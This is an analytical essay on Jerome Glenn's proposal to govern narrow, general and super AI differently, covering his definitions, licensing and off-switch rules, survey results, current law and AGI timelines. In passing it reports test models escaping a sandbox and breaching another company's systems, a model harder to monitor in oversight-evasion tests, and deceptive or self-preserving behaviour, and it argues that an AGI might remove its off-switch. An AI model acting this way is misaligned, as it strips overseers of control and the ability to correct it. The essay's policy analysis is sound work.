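# Jerome Glenn's case for governing narrow, general and super AI differently

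## Glenn's definitions of narrow, general and super AI

Jerome C. Glenn is a futurist who heads The Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, D.C. He argues that people use the single term "AI" for three different things, and that each needs its own rules. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) refers to tools with limited purposes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would learn, rewrite its own code and deal with unfamiliar problems about as well as humans or better. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would choose its own goals and act beyond human control and understanding. Glenn believes humans can still shape the passage from ANI to AGI, which he calls the transition, but may have no direct way to steer what follows. The institutions needed to govern the transition would take years to build, and he considers governing it the hardest management problem humanity has faced.

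The Millennium Project began in 1996 and studies long-range global questions through a network of regional groups, according to Wikipedia's *The Millennium Project*. Glenn also chairs a panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a body of former Assembly presidents. He sketched the three kinds of AI in *Global Governance of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2021), written for a foresight meeting at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. He then wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* for the European Commission, which was planning its research programme for 2025 to 2027, according to The Millennium Project (2023). The project's own study began with *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), which collected the views of 55 experts. It continued in 2024 with *State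 of the Future 20.0*, in which a larger panel rated possible rules. In 2025 Glenn published a book, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, and made the case more briefly in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, in the journal *Horizons*. The most recent text is the project's account of an interview with him, *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (2026).

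### What separates the three kinds

Glenn's wording has changed along the way. Three of these texts define all three kinds, and the differences between them matter for the argument.

| Text | ANI | AGI | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission paper, 2023 (Glenn) | Each application has one specific purpose | Solves new problems much as humans do, toward goals that humans set; keeps rewriting its own code | AGI so advanced that it picks its own goals and strategies without humans knowing or understanding |
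| First study report, 2023 (The Millennium Project) | Today's AI, with narrower purposes | General-purpose; learns, edits its code and acts autonomously on novel problems, as well as humans or better | AGI that has become independent of humans and keeps growing in intelligence and reach |
| *Horizons* article, 2025 (Glenn) | Anything from a cancer-diagnosis tool to generative AI | Learns, edits its code to become more intelligent, reasons abstractly, acts autonomously | Probably more intelligent than all humans together; sets its own goals; escapes human control |

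Glenn uses several criteria together, rather than ability alone, to distinguish narrow, general and super AI: the breadth of tasks a system can do, whether it can modify itself, whether it acts without step-by-step direction, who sets its goals, and whether humans still control and understand it. In the Commission paper he objected to the common definition of AGI as "human-level" intelligence because narrow systems already beat people at protein folding, Go, lip reading and much else.

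A system could have some of these properties without the others. It could be very broad but unable to change its own code, or fairly unintelligent but still develop goals that nobody gave it. It could also be far more intelligent than humanity and still follow instructions. Glenn has no category for this last case because he includes the loss of human control in his definition of ASI. His claim that humans cannot govern ASI is therefore partly true by definition. His prediction that a sufficiently intelligent system would escape human control needs evidence, and a critic can accept his definitions while rejecting that prediction.

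The criterion about goals has changed most. The Commission paper draws a clear boundary between AGI, whose goals humans set, and ASI, which sets its own. The first study report replaced the clause about humans with a reference to autonomous action. A Finnish group that worked with the definitions a month later, FFRC (2023), restored the human role, describing AGI as tackling problems "set by humans". Glenn is inconsistent on this point in the *Horizons* article. His illustration of AGI starts with a system "given an objective", which then queries databases, phones people and rewrites its code to achieve it. Later, in a list of dangers, he warns that AGI might evolve objectives of its own, which is the Commission paper's criterion for ASI.

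The two passages are consistent if humans give an AGI its first goal and it becomes ASI when it replaces that goal. On this reading, a system already in use becomes ASI through a change in its behaviour, without a product launch. That would explain why Glenn wants software to audit an AGI continuously. It also fits his family analogy, in which ANI is a young child whose parents decide everything, AGI is a teenager over whom they have some control, and ASI is an adult over whom they have none. But teenagers grow up gradually, and a rule that applies to one kind of AI but not the next needs a date on which a system changes from one to the other.

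### The grey area

Glenn concedes that some systems fall between ANI and AGI. His examples in the Commission paper were Gato, a single DeepMind neural network that could perform 604 different tasks, from captioning images to stacking blocks with a robot arm; Wu Dao 2.0, a Chinese model trained on text and images; and ChatGPT. He called such systems general-purpose AI and warned readers not to confuse them with AGI, because a system can do many things without devising its own approach to a new and complex problem.

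By 2025 Glenn had changed which systems he placed in each category. In *Horizons* he counted generative AI, including programs that write code and make films, as narrow. He placed AI agents, which break a request into steps, adjust to the user's habits and ask for more information when a result falls short, in the grey area between narrow and general AI. The technology behind ChatGPT had therefore moved from the grey area to the narrow category in about two years, and ANI had expanded from software with "a single specific purpose" to include software that will attempt almost any task involving text or pictures. One defence is that Glenn cares most about control, and a chatbot that only answers questions may well pose less of a control problem than an agent that acts. But the definition of "narrow" then depends very little on breadth, and a regulator who read the word literally would misclassify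 the most widely used AI products in the world.

### GPT-6 Astra against the criteria

GPT-6 Astra, an agent model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful test case because it is much closer to Glenn's description of AGI than any system available to him in 2023.

GPT-6 Astra meets the criterion of breadth. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists a formatted legal contract, a 3D game, a printed circuit board, a draft tax return and help with a mathematical result on gaps between primes as examples of its work.

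Astra can solve novel problems, with some qualifications. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the system has to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It scored lower on professional work, with 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Glenn sets no minimum score, so it is hard to say how much the weaker results should count against Astra.

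Astra acts autonomously in the ordinary sense because it operates software directly, whereas earlier assistants mostly advised a person what to do next. Someone still has to give it the task. Glenn does not say how long a system must work unsupervised, or on what, to "act autonomously".

Astra most plausibly falls short of Glenn's definition of AGI on self-modification. Axios reported that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI, but described nothing in the released product that lets Astra retrain itself. If "edit its code" means altering the network that produces its behaviour, then on this evidence Astra does not qualify and belongs in the grey area. If it means writing itself new tools when a task calls for them, a capable coding agent can already do that, and Astra has a fair claim to be AGI in Glenn's sense. Glenn has never said which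 he means. He also has not said whether the criterion covers a company whose models help to train their successors, where the self-improvement is real but no single system improves itself.

Humans set Astra's goals. Amelia Glaese, a research vice-president at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had taken care to teach it to stay within what the user intended. That fits the Commission paper's definition of AGI and rules out ASI, at least as a description of the design. A model's behaviour is harder to classify. In July OpenAI had disclosed that models in testing had escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model that breaks out to finish an assigned task is still serving a human's goal, but from outside it may look the same as one that breaks out for ends of its own.

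Humans had some control over Astra, since OpenAI slowed its release for extra safety testing and let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities. It is less clear how well humans understand the model. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, though it still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require.

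Nobody can fully test the last part of Glenn's ASI definition, that the system acts without human awareness, because an evaluation may miss a hidden goal.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

On the day of the release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia had a financial interest in OpenAI's success. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra's training and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang had also declared in March that AGI had arrived, defining it then as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia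 CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. His September post did not mention that benchmark.

The AGI Society, a scholarly association for the field, reviewed the evidence a week after the release and concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It also found that neither man had specified a definition. The Next Web disagreed about Brockman. It took him to be using the wording of OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 declined to call Astra AGI based on that benchmark. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage proposed a stricter test of ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. They would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

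None of these measures includes the ability of an AI to rewrite its own code, which Glenn has included in all his definitions of AGI since 2023. Someone can therefore accept Brockman's claim without accepting that AGI as Glenn defines it exists, and a government that wanted to license AGI, as Glenn proposes, could not use an existing industry test.

### Grading systems instead of drawing one line

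In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the "Levels of AGI" framework, which avoids a single threshold by grading performance and generality separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that a general system is Competent when it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, Expert at the 90th, Virtuoso at the 99th and Superhuman when it outperforms everyone. The grade below Competent is Emerging, the only one that general systems had reached by about 2024. The framework grades narrow systems on the same scale and rates the Go program AlphaGo as Virtuoso. Autonomy has a separate scale, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes as a measure of how humans and the system interact, not a requirement for being general.

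This handles two cases that fit poorly into Glenn's scheme. A narrow tool that beats every human counts as narrow and superhuman. A general system that outperforms everyone but still takes orders counts as superhuman with low autonomy. Glenn would have to call that system either an unusually good AGI or an ASI that meets only half the definition.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the framework still treats generality as a yes-or-no matter and proposed five degrees based on the range of tasks a system masters, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. The percentiles are also hard to apply. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the framework's levels, acknowledges that existing benchmarks miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam is a share of the test, so it does not show what proportion of skilled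 adults would have done worse.

Glenn's categories are cruder than the DeepMind grid, but they have an advantage for licensing. A system either needs a licence or does not, so a law has to draw a line somewhere. A legislator who adopted the grid would still have to choose the square where the obligations begin. I expect that choice would be easier to defend than a definition of AGI, though, because it could rest on performance and autonomy without requiring agreement on what general intelligence is.

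### One name for every kind

Glenn opened his *Horizons* article by complaining that different kinds of AI "become fused under the one overarching term". The US government has since adopted a different overarching term for them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Defence specialists already used the phrase for something different, or at least narrower, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

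According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines "Super Intelligence" by pointing to the existing statutory definition of AI. US officials can therefore use the term for tax-preparation software, which Glenn listed as narrow AI in 2021, although he reserves it for systems beyond human control. The statutory definition covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Glenn's ASI defines its own objectives, so on a literal reading it is the only kind of AI in his scheme that the definition excludes.

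For now, only the vocabulary has changed. Dickey noted in *AI by any other name?*, the day after the signing, that existing legal definitions stand. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, so the legal meaning could still change. Meanwhile, federal web pages use both names, and Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted in December that Congress would use "SI" only for frontier language models at or near superintelligence. That usage would restore a distinction between ordinary and superhuman AI, but it would still lack Glenn's middle category, general AI, on which his case for acting now depends.

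## Different rules for each kind of AI

Glenn wants separate rules for general AI because he thinks it would cause harm through its own actions, while most harm from narrow AI comes from people misusing it. He also thinks humans could not govern super AI directly, so he argues that anyone who wants to influence super AI must regulate general AI before super AI emerges from it.

### Misuse and independent action

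In the Commission paper, Glenn gave MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines, as an example of misuse. When researchers set it to look for toxic molecules, it listed 40,000 in less than six hours. The program had no aim of its own, so governments could reduce the danger by controlling who uses such software and for what. In *Future of AGI*, a set of conference slides, Glenn (2025) wrote that AGI would be an "actor that can use tools". A ban on misuse does little about an actor that nobody is directing, so Glenn called in *Horizons* for further rules on "the independent action of AGI".

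This division leaves out accidents. A self-driving car that fails to detect a pedestrian can kill even if nobody misuses it and it pursues no goal of its own. Testing requirements and liability laws exist largely for failures like this, so rules for narrow AI need to cover more than Glenn's first step implies.

AI also starts acting independently earlier than Glenn's scheme suggests. A UN scientific panel warned in July 2026 that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is growing, according to UN News (2026). Glenn places agents in the grey area below AGI, and in *Horizons* he cited deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in existing models. The evidence makes his concern more urgent, but a regulator who waited for AGI before writing rules on independent action would be late.

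Glenn's argument has a gap in the step from ASI back to AGI, because humans might be able to prevent ASI even if they could not govern it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving today's safe applications available. David Wood, who helped write the questions for Glenn's study, wrote in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, on his blog dw2 (2025), that he now cares less about governing AGI as it arrives than about pausing work that could lead to it. He guessed that the chance of a pause was about two in three, while one commenter put it at 1%.

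Glenn's conclusion is strongest if a pause would fail. He describes a race in which each company thinks it must reach AGI before a less responsible rival does. That is a good reason to doubt that everyone would stop, but also a reason to doubt that everyone would accept licensing. Licensing could also amount to a pause, because an authority with the power to license AGI could refuse every application.

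### The parenting comparison

Glenn argues for acting before ASI emerges by comparing ANI to a child, AGI to a teenager and ASI to an adult. Parents who want to raise good adults focus on the transition from childhood to adolescence, so he concludes that people who want to shape ASI should focus on the transition from ANI to AGI.

Glenn's comparison with raising children illustrates his conclusion but gives little reason to believe it. People know that upbringing matters because they have watched many generations of children carry their character into adulthood, but nobody has watched an AGI become an ASI. Teenagers also cannot rewrite their own brains, and they have social instincts that their parents did not have to design. The comparison is weakest for adults, who leave their parents' control but are still constrained by laws and by other people about as strong as they are, whereas an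 ASI more intelligent than all of humanity would not be.

Glenn makes one sensible point about timing, that influence is easiest early. But early influence is only worth having if it lasts, and Glenn relies on a separate claim about initial conditions to argue that it will.

### Would the initial conditions last?

Initial conditions are the values, safeguards and technical limits that developers build into AGI before releasing it. In the abstract of the Commission paper, Glenn wrote that they "will determine" whether ASI benefits humanity. Later in the paper, he wrote that they "determine or at least influence" how beneficial it is. He acknowledged in an endnote that ASI might develop in parallel with AGI or from a separate origin, but said the paper assumes otherwise. His public message remains firm. In an August press release from The Millennium Project (2026), he said that if people get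 the initial conditions wrong, "there may be no second chance".

The choice of verb matters a lot for policy. If initial conditions determine what ASI does, getting them right justifies almost any effort. If they only influence it, governments have to compare that influence with what they could achieve by preventing ASI. If ASI comes from somewhere else, rules for AGI might not cover it. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, his slides for the former UN Assembly presidents, Glenn (2026) noted that some people expect ASI to emerge from the interactions of millions of AGI agents. Designing each agent well would not determine how they all behave together, just as careful drivers still produce traffic jams.

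Glenn does not explain why a system that keeps rewriting its code would preserve the values it started with. It might, because a system that judges each proposed change by its present goals will tend to reject changes to those goals. But this argument is much stronger for goals than for limits on what the system can do. An AGI with the goal of curing a disease has a reason to keep that goal, but it may also have a reason to remove its off-switch, because it can't work on a cure while it is off. The argument also assumes that the system can predict the effects of its own edits, and small mistakes could add up over thousands of them. The system would also protect a bad goal as firmly as a good one, which supports Glenn's insistence on getting the goals right the first time.

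Glenn's definition of ASI creates another problem, because an ASI that sets its own goals may discard those that humans gave it as an AGI. The initial conditions would then matter only if the old values guided its choice of new goals. That is possible, but Glenn's case depends on an ASI that is free enough to escape human control and still guided enough by its original values to treat humans well, and he doesn't explain what would produce one.

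A participant in the survey behind The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) proposed that developers prevent an AGI from changing its source code, training data or security settings. The AGI could only suggest improvements for developers to consider in the next release. This would protect the initial conditions far better than letting the system rewrite itself under supervision. But it would also rule out the self-modification that Glenn normally treats as a defining feature of AGI, so the safest rule for AGI may be one that prevents anyone from building AGI as he defines it.

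### The rules Glenn wants for AGI

Glenn's central proposal is to require a licence before an AGI is released. The developer would have to prove in an independent audit that the AGI was safe and aligned with recognised values. A UN agency would certify each country's licensing procedure. Because the AGI could change after passing, software embedded in it would continue the audit and connect the AGI to the national regulator. If the AGI did something unexpected, this software would pause it and start an investigation into the cause.

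An AGI could not operate its own power switch or another AGI's, except by a procedure set in advance, and it could copy itself only under human supervision. Governments would set criteria for when it may act autonomously, carry out unannounced inspections and pass liability laws. Users would keep a log, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. The UN agency would watch for early signs of ASI. In his 2025 slides, Glenn added that users should accept a "safety pause link" to a national authority.

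Many of these rules would be just as useful for other AI. One survey participant pointed out that security and deepfakes are concerns across the whole field, and a duty to identify output as artificial makes as much sense for a chatbot as for an AGI. The rules that depend most on Glenn's categories are those requiring continuous audits of changing code, supervision of self-improvement and self-replication, and monitoring for ASI.

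### A convention in two parts

Glenn also wants his categories written into international law. The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which 230 political, business and academic leaders signed, asked the General Assembly to form a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN Convention on AI. One section of the convention would cover ANI and the other AGI, and the treaty could lead to a specialised agency for all forms of AI. States could presumably use the ANI section to build on principles they already accept, while negotiating new obligations, such as licensing, in the AGI section.

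The UN panel that Glenn chairs took a slightly different approach in 2025, proposing a framework convention on AGI alone. Villalobos and Maas (2024) explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that states using such treaties first agree on general commitments and then add detailed protocols. That suits a technology whose definition is unsettled, though a protocol must eventually specify which systems it covers. José Jaime Villalobos sits on Glenn's panel, and by May 2026 he was leading work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, on a draft treaty covering both AI and AGI.

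### What the 2023 survey found

The Millennium Project tested these ideas in a Real-Time Delphi, an online survey in which participants could read one another's comments and revise their answers until it closed. It ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The project's national groups sought lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists as well as AI specialists. In all, 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. Later accounts differ, with *Horizons* giving 299 people from 47 countries and the page for The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) giving 335 from 65. About 39% of participants came from Europe and 3% from Africa, and Glenn took part. The results show the views of an interested network and are not a representative poll of AI experts.

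Participants scored 41 possible requirements out of ten, and the project published the share who gave each a 9 or 10. These are the ones that bear most directly on Glenn's argument:

| Requirement | Rated 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI | 74% |
| Humans and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that violates operating rules | 70% |
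| Monitoring for early signs of ASI | 59% |
| The developer proves safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% |
| A clear distinction between governing AGI and governing ANI | 49% |
| Certified licensing procedures include continuous audit systems | 44% |
| Humans supervise self-improvement and self-replication | 41% |
| National licensing procedures for AGI | 39% |
| Embedded software audits every AGI in real time | 29% |

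Participants favoured being able to stop an AGI much more than the licensing and auditing at the centre of Glenn's plan. Real-time auditing ranked near the bottom of the list. A low figure does not imply opposition, though, because this measure treats a score of 8 the same as a score of 1. One participant gave governance software a 7 because the idea was appealing but seemed unrealistic.

The survey then asked how effective five models of global governance would be.

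| Model | High or very high | Votes: high or very high | Votes: 50/50 | Votes: low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, businesses, academics and NGOs, assisted by narrow AI systems | 51% | 90 | 54 | 35 |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with existing UN and trade bodies | 47% | 85 | 54 | 45 |
| AGI that emerges from many developers and has no owner | 45% | 84 | 57 | 46 |
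| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 75 | 41 | 64 |
| A UN AI agency with one division for ANI and another for AGI | 41% | 78 | 63 | 49 |

The model closest to Glenn's categories came last, but by less than one percentage point, and the plan for supervised chip centres received more low ratings. The two-division agency had the most undecided votes of the five models. Only about half of those who rated the winning model found it convincing.

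Comments on the two divisions explain some of the hesitation. Several participants expected the fields to overlap and the divisions to disagree over borderline cases. Others noted that the boundary would move as definitions changed, and some saw no benefit in a split. One thought the distinction would become irrelevant once AGI emerged. Supporters were cautious too. One would accept the plan as an experiment, with continuous monitoring. Another agreed that ANI and AGI are clearly different, comparing them to tools and people, but concluded that humans should consult AGIs and reach agreements with them. Glenn's parenting comparison could lead to that conclusion as easily as to his own. In answer to a later question, a participant recommended a single division with experts on both kinds of AI.

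These objections are mostly about bureaucracy, and someone who shares them could still want stricter rules for AGI. The wording of the question may also have hurt the proposal, because it put "frontier models", the most advanced systems of the day, in the ANI division. The office responsible for narrow tools would therefore also have handled any system about to become AGI.

### Does existing law cover only narrow AI?

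Glenn's case for new law depends partly on the claim that existing law doesn't cover AGI. In *AGI Background*, his organisation, The Millennium Project, listed the EU AI Act among measures that "address ANI, not AGI", and in his 2025 slides he asked for an "EU AI Act 2.0" for AGI. The former Assembly presidents had put it more mildly in their 2024 Seoul Declaration, quoted by dw2, writing that existing efforts "focused more on narrower forms of AI".

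The milder version is fair, but the text of the EU Act contradicts the stronger one. The Act has a category for general-purpose models, and the definition quoted alongside artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111* requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, which include those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*. An AGI sold in Europe would easily meet that test.

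EU lawmakers also considered loss of control. The risks listed in the European Commission's *Recital 110* include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. Providers must evaluate a model before first placing it on the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* sets out. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, adds requirements for providers that follow it. They must always assess four risks, including loss of control, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm BCLP says they also send the EU's AI Office a safety report before release.

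California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around oversight. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law, also covers loss of control.

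Glenn is right that these laws lack most of what he wants. None of them requires developers to get a licence before release, build in an off-switch or connect their models to a continuous government audit. The EU definition also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a dangerous system could escape at that stage. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn proposed licensing the development of AGI as well as its use, which would address this problem. These are arguments for stronger duties on advanced models, but they do not show that lawmakers overlooked general AI.

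### Measurable thresholds and Glenn's categories

Existing laws avoid defining AGI by using things that officials can measure. The EU Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a figure developers can estimate before training begins. But computing power is an indirect measure of danger. As methods improve, a smaller model can become as capable as an older one above the threshold. The amount of computing power used in training also doesn't indicate whether a system can rewrite itself.

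A capability test is closer to the real concern and stays relevant as the technology changes, but somebody has to run the tests, and a model may reveal some of its abilities only after release. Revenue is the crudest of the three. It spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it is a poor measure of risk, because a start-up, a criminal group or a military laboratory could build a dangerous system with no sales. In the Commission paper, Glenn worried about criminal use of AGI, which a revenue threshold would do nothing to address.

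Glenn's own criteria, especially self-modification and autonomy, describe the danger better than any of these measures, but they are much harder to use as a legal boundary. As a reader of Wood's blog put it, the line between better AI and AGI is hard to draw, so developers will probably keep improving AI until it becomes AGI. A more workable law would use computing power or tested capability to decide which developers must face scrutiny, then impose stricter duties when a model can copy itself, alter its own code or work for long periods without supervision.

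Glenn has already moved some way towards this. The framework convention he described in *Horizons* would have "clear risk tiers", with standards and licensing at the lower levels, joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI, and red lines that developers must not cross. In the May 2026 slides he also split AGI into three stages. He usually insists that AGI must be able to modify itself, but the first stage requires only human-level ability across diverse cognitive tasks, and he noted that some people think AI has already reached it. AI begins to rewrite itself in the second stage, and the third is the transition to ASI. A single licence for everything called AGI would treat the first two stages alike, although most of the dangers he describes begin with the second. If the rules have to vary with risk within AGI, there is little reason for the tiers to stop at AGI's lower boundary, where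 today's agents are.

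## How long governance takes and how soon AGI may come

Governments would need years to agree on rules like these. Glenn's case for starting now compares how long it takes to build governance for AGI with how long it takes to build AGI. If the two take about equally long, work has to start at once, because any delay lets AGI arrive first. If governance takes much longer, AGI arrives first even if work starts today, so governments also need something quicker. Glenn draws the first conclusion, but the figures he has given since 2024 better fit the case where governance takes much longer.

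### Glenn's dates

Glenn has often estimated since 2021 when AGI will arrive, and occasionally how long governance would take. His main estimates are below, with the calendar years they imply. The figure for November 2025 comes from The Millennium Project's *Jerome Glenn Publishes New Article on AGI Governance* (2025), which summarises an article he wrote for the Club of Rome, an international group best known for its 1972 warning about the limits to economic growth.

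| Text | When AGI may come | Years implied | Time for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD slides, October 2021 | As soon as 10 years | From 2031 | 10 or more years: 2031 or later |
| Commission paper, February 2023 | 10 to 20 years | 2033–2043 | 10, 20 or more years: 2033, 2043 or later |
| First study report, 2023 | Less than 10 years | Before 2033 | – |
| Survey report, April 2024 | 3 to 5 years | 2027–2029 | – |
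| *Horizons* article, 2025 | Within 5 years | By 2030 | "Years" |
| *Future of AGI* slides, June 2025 | 5 years or fewer | By 2030 | A target of 3 years: 2028 |
| Club of Rome article, November 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 | – |
| Slides for former UN Assembly presidents, May 2026 | 2 to 5 years, for AGI that rewrites its own code | 2028–2031 | – |
| Press release, August 2026 | "Within the next few years" | No date | – |

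Glenn's dates for AGI do not move steadily closer. The range he gave in April 2024 ended in 2029, and the one he gave nineteen months later ended in 2035. The Commission paper gives two estimates, ten to twenty years in the summary and possibly before 2030 in the introduction. In a passage of the same paper that reads oddly now, Glenn reasoned that AGI would probably take ten more years, so "there is time" to list the initial conditions and revisit the list repeatedly.

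His dates vary partly because they refer to different things. The May 2026 figure, for example, applies only to AGI that rewrites itself. But they vary mostly because he usually passes on other people's forecasts, with phrases such as "many AGI experts believe", and the date depends on whom he has in mind. His project concedes on its page for the study that "credible experts disagree on timing".

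In *Horizons* Glenn relied on Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who says that the "San Francisco Consensus" puts AGI three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030 counting from 2025. Glenn (2026) repeated the estimate in an essay written in January. In his slides he also quotes the heads of AI companies. In June 2025 he cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expected AGI in five or ten years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected it during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By May 2026 he was reporting that Altman had moved his estimate from 2030 to 2028. The company heads see unreleased models, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they also raise money on the expectation that AGI is close.

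Opinions in the project's first study report varied more widely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought general-purpose AI might take 20 years or less and did not rule out five. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI developer SingularityNET, thought it might take just a few years. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another to work at the scale of AGI, though he thought it could take much longer. Russell later sat on Glenn's UN panel, which agreed in 2025 that AGI "might well be developed within 5 Years", though that wording does not commit any member to a probability.

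Glenn went further in an interview recorded on 7 July 2026, according to Di Berardo's *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (2026). He argued that there are already signs of emerging ASI and that the window for acting in advance is small and may be closing rapidly. Since he expects ASI to grow out of AGI, the remark seems to imply that AGI is already here. Yet less than six weeks later, his project's press release still described today's AI as narrow and put systems more capable than humans a few years away. He may have meant early warnings, such as the deceptive behaviour in existing models that he cites elsewhere. That reading would fit his other dates. If he meant that ASI itself is now emerging, a treaty that takes ten years can't be the answer.

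### A ten-year treaty begun in 2024

A treaty process that began in April 2024 and took ten years, the shortest time in the Commission paper, would end in April 2034. The April 2024 survey report put AGI in 2027 to 2029, so the treaty would arrive five to seven years late. If the process took twenty years, the treaty would be 15 to 17 years late. A ten-year process starting in May 2026 would end in 2036, five to eight years after the estimate for self-rewriting AGI in that month's slides. Of Glenn's estimates since April 2024, only the Club of Rome range leaves room for a ten-year treaty, and only if AGI comes at the end of that range.

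Glenn has responded by shortening the time he allows for governance. In June 2025 he asked for a UN agency and national licensing within three years, and he repeated the request that November in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025). Three years is a target, less than a third of his own minimum estimate of how long governance takes, and he admits that meeting it would require political leaders to act faster than they ever have. He often quotes Hinton's view that regulation may be impossible but that people have to try.

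Glenn wrote in the Commission paper that governance should exist before AGI does, because AGI would otherwise evolve too fast for regulators to catch up. In *Horizons* he warned that once many forms of AGI and ASI are "permeating the Internet", later attempts at regulation may be irrelevant. A treaty that arrived in 2034 would probably still have some value, though these warnings imply it would have almost none. It could cover the next generation of systems, and several years of negotiation would give governments contacts and a shared vocabulary to use in an emergency. But these benefits are modest compared with shaping the initial conditions, which is what Glenn wants governance to do.

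These timelines are a reason to start some form of governance now, but they don't particularly favor a treaty. A weaker rule that takes effect in 2028 could do more than a strong one that takes effect in 2034. Governments can pursue both a treaty and domestic rules, as long as they don't use the treaty talks as a reason to delay the domestic rules.

### Are rules premature?

In *Horizons*, Glenn answered critics who think that AI governance is premature and would stop valuable innovation. They argue against creating new UN bodies until it is clearer what existing agencies cannot do. Glenn called this short-sighted. He wrote that licensing systems and a UN agency might take years to build, and meanwhile nothing is stopping innovation or the race to AGI. He had made the point more bluntly in the Commission paper, where he wrote that AGI development would have "ten or more years" before anyone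 could enforce a rule against it. He wrote that the critics' worry "over-rates how fast international management can be created".

This reply and his call for urgency both assume that treaties are slow, but that assumption can't fully support both. If governance takes ten years, developers can relax, but only because AGI will probably exist before the rules do. If governments met his three-year target, the rules would take effect in 2028, when companies may still be building AGI, and the reassurance would no longer hold. Glenn would then have to argue that the rules are worth the innovation they prevent or delay. He has the start of such an argument, unrelated to timing, because he counts the loss of AGI's benefits among the dangers of managing it badly.

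Glenn's reply also does not address a better version of the objection that regulation is premature, which is that early rules may be bad. One participant in his 2023 survey wrote that people cannot regulate AI effectively until they understand how it works and what abilities emerge. For example, a treaty that adopted Glenn's definition of narrow AI in February 2023 would have been out of date within two years.

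The objection also has supporters inside the UN. In his May 2026 slides, Glenn relayed an account from Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI and said most members worried more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power. Some resisted material they considered hypothetical, including the possible consequences of losing control. Bengio said the resistance came from "ordinary academics" as well as members with industry ties, so commercial interest can't explain all of it.

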